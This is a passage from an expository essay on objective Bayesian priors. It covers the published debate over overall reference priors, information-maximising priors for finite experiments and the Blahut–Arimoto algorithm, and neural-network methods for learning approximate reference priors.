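However, the posterior mean of each μᵢ is now about half of its observation xᵢ. Berger and colleagues point out that many statisticians prefer such shrunken estimates, which have a smaller total squared error. But shrinkage works badly for a mean that is far from the others. If one true mean is 5 and the squares of the other 99 sum to 75, the 95% interval for that mean under this prior contains 5 only about one time in ten, whereas the reference interval, xᵢ ± 1.96, contains it 95% of the time. Sivaganesan asked why the estimates should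 shrink towards zero and not towards some other value. The model gives no reason to choose zero if the hundred means are unrelated.

The family must consist of proper priors. For height and weight, Berger and colleagues tried a family of improper priors indexed by an angle, with a uniform prior on the angle. The result was the ordinary average, which had already proved worse than either of the two priors it combines.

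### The exchange in print

Rousseau called it "disturbing" to change the prior with the quantity of interest. Ideally, she wrote, one would have a single prior and let different loss functions (measures of how serious an error is) represent different purposes. But she thought the paper never defined what it means for an overall prior to behave well, and she asked why reference posteriors should be the target at all. Her doubts were strongest for models with very many or infinitely many parameters. In these models, the influence of the prior does not vanish as data accumulate, and a prior that gives good estimates of a whole curve can work very badly for some feature of it.

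Datta and Liseo preferred the hierarchical method because its result does not depend on a list of questions. Two researchers who use the distance method on the same model may get different "overall" priors if they have different quantities in mind. Datta and Liseo also thought it hopeless to expect a good automatic prior for 1000 categories with three observations and no outside guidance. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña considered the distance method more promising, but found both methods arbitrary as long as the analyst picks the family. They described the paper as "more of a brainstorming than a systematic treatment".

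Berger and colleagues agreed with that description. After years of work on the problem, they had accepted that they would not find a general solution. They also agreed that the hierarchical method is preferable to the distance method where a suitable family exists. They advise using a common reference prior if there is one, looking for a natural hierarchical structure if there isn't, and trying the distance method or a geometric mean only if both fail. In response to Rousseau, they accepted that in models with infinitely many parameters it can be hard to find a satisfactory prior for even one quantity.

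Berger, Bernardo and Sun also doubt that any overall prior can be optimal for everything, and they settle for one that is reasonable for the quantities people are likely to ask about. An analyst with only one question therefore has no reason to accept the compromise. For the share of a single category, the Beta(½, ½) prior is as easy to use as the weight 1/m and avoids the low limits that 1/m gives for empty categories.

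## When data are few: maximising information without the infinite limit

Reference priors are defined for unlimited data, which is far from a case with three observations in 1000 categories. A researcher who knows a coin will be tossed only ten times could instead look for the prior that maximises the expected information from those ten tosses.

### One toss, then two

For a single coin toss, the prior that maximises expected information puts probability 1/2 on each of θ = 0 and θ = 1, and the expected information is one bit.

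Two tosses add a third point. Give the fair coin probability w and split the rest equally between the two extreme coins. One head and one tail then has probability w/2, and the expected information in bits is

h(w/2) + 1 − 2w

where h(q) is the entropy of a coin with chance q of heads. The maximum is at w = 2/17, which leaves 15/34 for each extreme coin. No other prior on the range from 0 to 1 does better.

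| Expected information, in bits | One toss | Two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Best prior for that number of tosses | 1.000 | 1.087 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.443 | 0.697 |
| Uniform prior | 0.279 | 0.476 |

The priors that maximise expected information from a few tosses lead to strange posteriors. After one toss that lands heads, the two-point prior gives a posterior with all its probability on a coin that always lands heads. If the researcher then tosses again and gets tails, Bayes's theorem divides zero by zero. The prior for two tosses does a little better. After two heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 0.97, compared with 0.83 under the Jeffreys prior, but after one head and one tail, all the posterior probability is on a fair coin.

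### Why the best prior is a few isolated points

Let f(θ) be the KL divergence of p(x | θ), the distribution of the data given θ, from p(x), the distribution the prior predicts. The expected information is the average of f over the prior, so when the prior maximises it, f has the same value at every θ to which the prior gives positive probability and is no higher at any other θ.

For n tosses of a coin,

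f(θ) = n [θ log θ + (1−θ) log(1−θ)] − (a polynomial in θ of degree at most n)

If the best prior spread its probability over an interval, f would be constant there, and a polynomial would have to match the logarithms in the first term exactly, which is impossible. So f reaches its maximum only at isolated points, and the prior can have probability only at those points. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) give a more general version of this argument in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*. They also note that, as an exception, the best prior is uniform if the unknown is a position on a circle and the errors are the same all the way round.

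James Berger, Bernardo and Manuel Mendoza studied this in a 1989 paper, *On priors that maximize expected information*. According to Abbott and Machta's *Far from Asymptopia* (2022), Berger, Bernardo and Mendoza called the best prior for k repetitions the "k-th reference prior" and treated it only as a tool for showing that the limit exists.

Engineers met the same mathematics earlier, when they worked out the capacity of communication channels. If θ is the signal sent and x is the signal received, the prior that maximises expected information is the distribution of signals that conveys the most information through the channel. By 1971 engineers had shown that when signal strength is limited and the noise is normally distributed, a transmitter does best by using only a few separate signal levels. If the levels were closer together, the receiver would confuse them too often.

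### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method for computing capacity in 1972. It also finds the best prior for a finite experiment:

1. List the candidate values of θ, for example on a fine grid, and give each the same probability.
2. Compute p(x), the probability of each possible data set under the current prior.
3. For each θ on the list, compute f(θ), the divergence of p(x | θ) from p(x).
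4. Multiply the probability of each θ by e^f(θ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the largest f(θ) is almost equal to the average of f over the prior.

The stopping rule works because the best achievable expected information always lies between that average and that maximum.

With two tosses and the three candidates 0, 1/2 and 1 for the probability of heads, each candidate starts with probability 1/3. The predictive probabilities of two heads, two tails and one of each are then 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Step 4 multiplies the probabilities of candidates 0 and 1 by 2.4 and that of the fair coin by 1.34, so after normalisation the fair coin's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.218. The next two rounds reduce it to 0.166 and 0.142, and it converges to 2/17, or about 0.118.

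The algorithm always converges to the best prior on the list. Mattingly and colleagues used it for a single normal measurement, with a standard error of 0.1, of a quantity between 0 and 1. The resulting prior concentrated on five points, and a grid ten times as fine gave the same five.

A grid is impractical when there are many parameters, since ten values for each of 26 parameters make 10²⁶ combinations. For these problems, Mattingly and colleagues fix the number of points and adjust their positions and weights to increase the expected information. The search can get stuck with two points in the same place. To check the result, one can compute f everywhere and add a point wherever it is too high.

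### Discreteness as a preference for simple models

Mattingly and colleagues regard the isolated points as an advantage. They start from the fact that real experiments are finite. For example, the mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin only 10,000 times during five years of internment.

They measure the size of a one-parameter problem by its Fisher length L, the integral of the square root of the Fisher information in all the data. This is roughly the number of values of θ that the data can distinguish. For m tosses of a coin it is π√m. In both their one-parameter examples, the coin and the normal measurement, the number of points in the best prior grew approximately as L^(4/3). Two of them, Michael Abbott and Benjamin Machta, derived this exponent in *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017). A hundred times as many tosses makes L ten times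 as large and gives about 22 times as many points, so the gaps between points shrink faster than the standard error. The best prior eventually approaches the Jeffreys prior. With one parameter, the choice between the two matters little even before that. For the normal measurement, the five points and the Jeffreys prior predict similar data.

With two parameters the difference is larger. Suppose a radioactive source contains equal amounts of two isotopes with unknown decay rates k₁ and k₂. At time t its activity, as a fraction of the initial activity, is

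y = ½ (e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t))

An experimenter measures y at two times, with a normal error of standard deviation σ. Each pair of decay rates, k₁ and k₂, predicts a pair of readings, and these predicted pairs form a thin strip. The Jeffreys prior spreads probability evenly over the area of the strip. When σ is large, the prior that maximises expected information uses only two points, one where nothing has decayed and one where everything has. As σ falls, points appear along the edge where k₁ = k₂, then along the other edges, and finally inside the strip.

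An edge of the strip is a simpler model with only one unknown rate. Mattingly and colleagues computed the expected information for σ = 0.1:

| Prior | Expected information, in nats |
|---|---|
| Best prior | 1.630 |
| Both rates equal, uniform along that edge | 1.418 |
| Jeffreys prior on both rates | 1.296 |
| Three corners of the strip only | 1.098 |
| One rate zero, or one rate infinite | about 0.85 |

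An experimenter who assumes equal rates therefore expects to learn more than one who uses the Jeffreys prior for both. Mattingly and colleagues take this as a reason to choose the simpler model, separate from the usual worry about fitting noise. But each figure is calculated as if its prior were right, and someone who wrongly assumes equal rates will get a precise estimate of a rate that neither isotope has. Mattingly and colleagues grant that the best prior almost certainly excludes the true parameter values. They reply that useful theories in physics also leave out details that are known to exist but that no available measurement can detect.

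### Twenty-six decay rates

Abbott and Machta extended the example to as many as 26 isotopes. In each model the experimenter takes 26 readings between times 1 and 5 with σ = 0.1, and only the number of unknown rates changes. Adding rates beyond the third has almost no visible effect on the readings.

They have a large effect on the Jeffreys prior. For readings at times 1, 2, …, d, the prior for the d values of e^(−k) is proportional to the product of the differences between every pair of them. With 26 rates there are 325 pairs, so the prior is tiny wherever many of the rates are close together. Abbott and Machta drew a million samples from this prior, and all the predicted readings fell in one small area. For a data set outside that area, the centre of the posterior lay more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit. The expected information under the Jeffreys prior was below one bit,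 whereas under the best prior the expected information was about the same with 26 rates as with three.

They also measured bias by how far f(θ) exceeds the expected information. This excess is zero wherever the best prior puts probability, and its largest value measures how badly a prior can mispredict the data for some true value of θ. With 26 rates, the largest excess was above 500 bits for the Jeffreys prior. Independent log-normal priors on the rates, a common choice for positive quantities, did better but also got worse as rates were added.

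Models of enzyme reactions showed the same problem on a smaller scale. The largest excess was about 14 bits for a reaction with three rate constants and 28 bits for one with eight.

Suppose a model is shaped like a long cone, with one parameter θ₁ along its length and d − 1 others across it, and the cone is too thin for the data to show the position across it. The volume at distance θ₁ from the tip grows as θ₁^(d−1), so the Jeffreys prior strongly favours the thick end. With d = 26 and a reading of 10 standard errors, the posterior mean is about 12 standard errors. The Jeffreys prior distorts the estimate for a similar reason in Stein's example with a hundred means, although there the data do measure every mean.

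More data would eventually remove the bias, but Abbott and Machta estimate that making all 26 rates visible would take about 10²⁶ repetitions. At one second each, that is more than 200 million times the age of the universe.

These results count against Jeffreys's general rule, which Berger, Bernardo and Sun also advise against for several parameters. Abbott and Machta did not test the sequential method. It works well on the cone when θ₁ is the quantity of interest. The first step gives the parameters across the cone a conditional prior that integrates to one for every θ₁, so the volume no longer affects the prior for θ₁, which is flat. For the isotopes the remedy is less clear, because the readings depend on all the rates and no single rate is the obvious quantity of interest.

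A large number of parameters does not always make the Jeffreys prior harmful either. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz, 2023) studies models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from many variables. It estimates the parameters by maximising the likelihood multiplied by the Jeffreys prior. In a large simulation where the number of parameters grew in proportion to the number of observations, a simple rescaling of these estimates removed most of the average bias, even where maximum likelihood gave no finite estimate. The simulation tested a point estimate, not a posterior, and its data carry far more information about each parameter than the 26 readings carry about each decay rate.

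### Bernardo's case for the limit

Bernardo's limit makes the prior depend on the kind of experiment and not on the sample size. A laboratory that repeats the experiment with twice the sample can therefore start from the same prior, and two researchers can pool their tosses without asking how many each had planned.

Mattingly and colleagues acknowledge that, under their finite rule, adding more data of the same kind can require a new prior and a fresh analysis. With reference priors, this happens only when the new data are of a different kind. Mattingly and colleagues defend their rule by treating the amount of data as part of the description of the experiment. Bernardo cannot object to that in principle, since he already lets the prior depend on the experiment's design, including its stopping rule.

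Bernardo has a stronger reply in the properties he requires of any objective method. One of them, given in his 2005 chapter, is that posteriors from repeated samples should concentrate on a region that contains the true value. The two-point prior fails this for a coin with chance 0.7 of heads, because every posterior puts all its probability on 0 or 1. In the dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla, he called a posterior sensible if, after careful scrutiny, one would be prepared to use it for scientific communication, and nobody would be prepared to report after one toss that a coin has two heads.

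For one parameter, or a few that the data determine well, Bernardo's side seems right. The finite rule gains some expected information, but its posterior gives no probability to values between the prior's discrete points. But for a model with dozens of parameters that no feasible experiment could determine, the infinite limit describes an experiment that nobody will run, and the prior derived from it can overwhelm the data. Neither side offers a convenient method for such models. Abbott and Machta concede that their best prior is hard to compute, and suggest looking for smooth priors that come close to it.

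### Learning a prior by optimisation

The 2009 simulation algorithm requires an integral over θ for every simulated data set, which becomes slow to compute with more than a few parameters. Several groups have instead chosen a flexible family of priors and adjusted the prior within it until the expected information stops rising.

The difficulty is p(x), which is an average over the prior being adjusted. *Learning Approximately Objective Priors* (Nalisnick and Smyth, 2017) replaces that average with the largest likelihood among values of θ drawn from the prior. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the substitution is meant to give a lower bound on the expected information. In one version, a function turns random noise into draws of θ from the prior. The user can then sample from the prior but has no formula for its density.

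They tested the method on a coin's probability of heads, a normal standard deviation and a Poisson rate, whose reference priors are known. In most comparisons it came closer to the known prior than the 2009 algorithm and an earlier sampling method, and it took a fraction of the time.

They also applied it to a variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates images from a few hidden numbers. Users normally give those numbers a standard normal prior. The learned prior had several peaks and a variance of roughly 200 instead of 1.

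Abbott and Machta found the bound too crude for their own models, where it favoured a prior with just two points at any noise level. The same problem arises for a coin with unknown probability θ of landing heads. If the maximum is taken over all values of θ, the bound is the average log of the ratio of the likelihood at the true value to the largest likelihood. This is never above zero. It is zero for coins that always land the same way and about −½ for coins in between after many tosses, so the bound is highest for a prior on the two extreme coins, however many tosses there are. Nalisnick and Smyth avoided this in their tests by taking the maximum over only 50 random draws, so their good results depend on that approximation as well as on the bound.

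Baillie, Van Biesbroeck and Gauchy (2025), in *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, extended the method to several parameters and to other divergences. A single-layer network turns 50 random normal numbers into parameter values. To find the posterior, they sample those random numbers given the data and pass them through the network, so they don't need a formula for the prior's density.

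The first test had four categories, with the Jeffreys prior as the target. The fitted prior put too much probability near 0 and 1, which is where the bound pushes it. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of samples, it was 0.05 to 0.08 from the Jeffreys prior, whereas two sets drawn from the Jeffreys prior itself differ by about 0.001. After 100 observations, the posteriors from the two priors were within 0.004 of each other.

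The second test used a model from earthquake engineering that gives the probability that a structure fails at a given strength of shaking. One parameter sets the strength at which half of structures fail, and the other, θ₂, sets how gradually the probability rises. For large θ₂ the Jeffreys prior falls off as 1/θ₂³, but the network's prior falls off as fast as a normal distribution. With 50 observations, the two priors gave posteriors that agreed well except in the upper tail of θ₂. The data can't correct that tail, because when θ₂ is very large every structure has a failure probability near 1/2 whatever the shaking, so the likelihood is nearly constant. Baillie and colleagues name the tails as the main thing to improve.

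A more flexible network might not help by itself, because training uses a finite number of simulated observations, ten in the first test, and the prior that exactly maximises information for a finite experiment puts all its probability on isolated points. The learned priors are smooth partly because the network is simple.

In *Deep Reference Priors*, Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2022) wanted a prior on the weights of an image classifier that was concentrated on isolated points. They use the name "reference prior" for the prior that maximises expected information from a finite amount of data. Each point of their prior is a complete neural network, and all the networks have equal probability. The expected information is then the entropy of the networks' averaged predictions minus the average entropy of each network's own predictions. It is high when each network is confident but the networks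 disagree. Computing it requires images but no labels, so unlabelled images can shape the prior before the labelled ones are used.

In the main experiments, the prior assigned probability to four networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method classified 85.5% of test images correctly with five labelled images per class and 93.5% with a hundred per class. FixMatch, an established method for learning from unlabelled images, scored 86% to 89% with four per class and 94.3% with a hundred.

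They also used labelled data from one task to prepare for another. The ideal prior for this purpose divides by the likelihood of the first data set, so that the second has the greatest possible influence. This would cancel the first data set altogether, so in practice they cancelled half of it by raising that likelihood to the power 1/2. On one pair of vehicle-recognition tasks, accuracy was 86%, compared with 66% for the usual approach of training on the first task and then continuing on the second.

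These scores are weak evidence about the prior itself. Gao and colleagues gave the disagreement term a weight of 0.1, instead of the 1 that the definition of expected information requires, and merged the prior and the likelihood into a single training objective. Varying the number of networks from 2 to 16 changed accuracy by at most two points. Accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, when they removed a device, borrowed from earlier methods, that stops the network from revising its predictions on lightly altered images.
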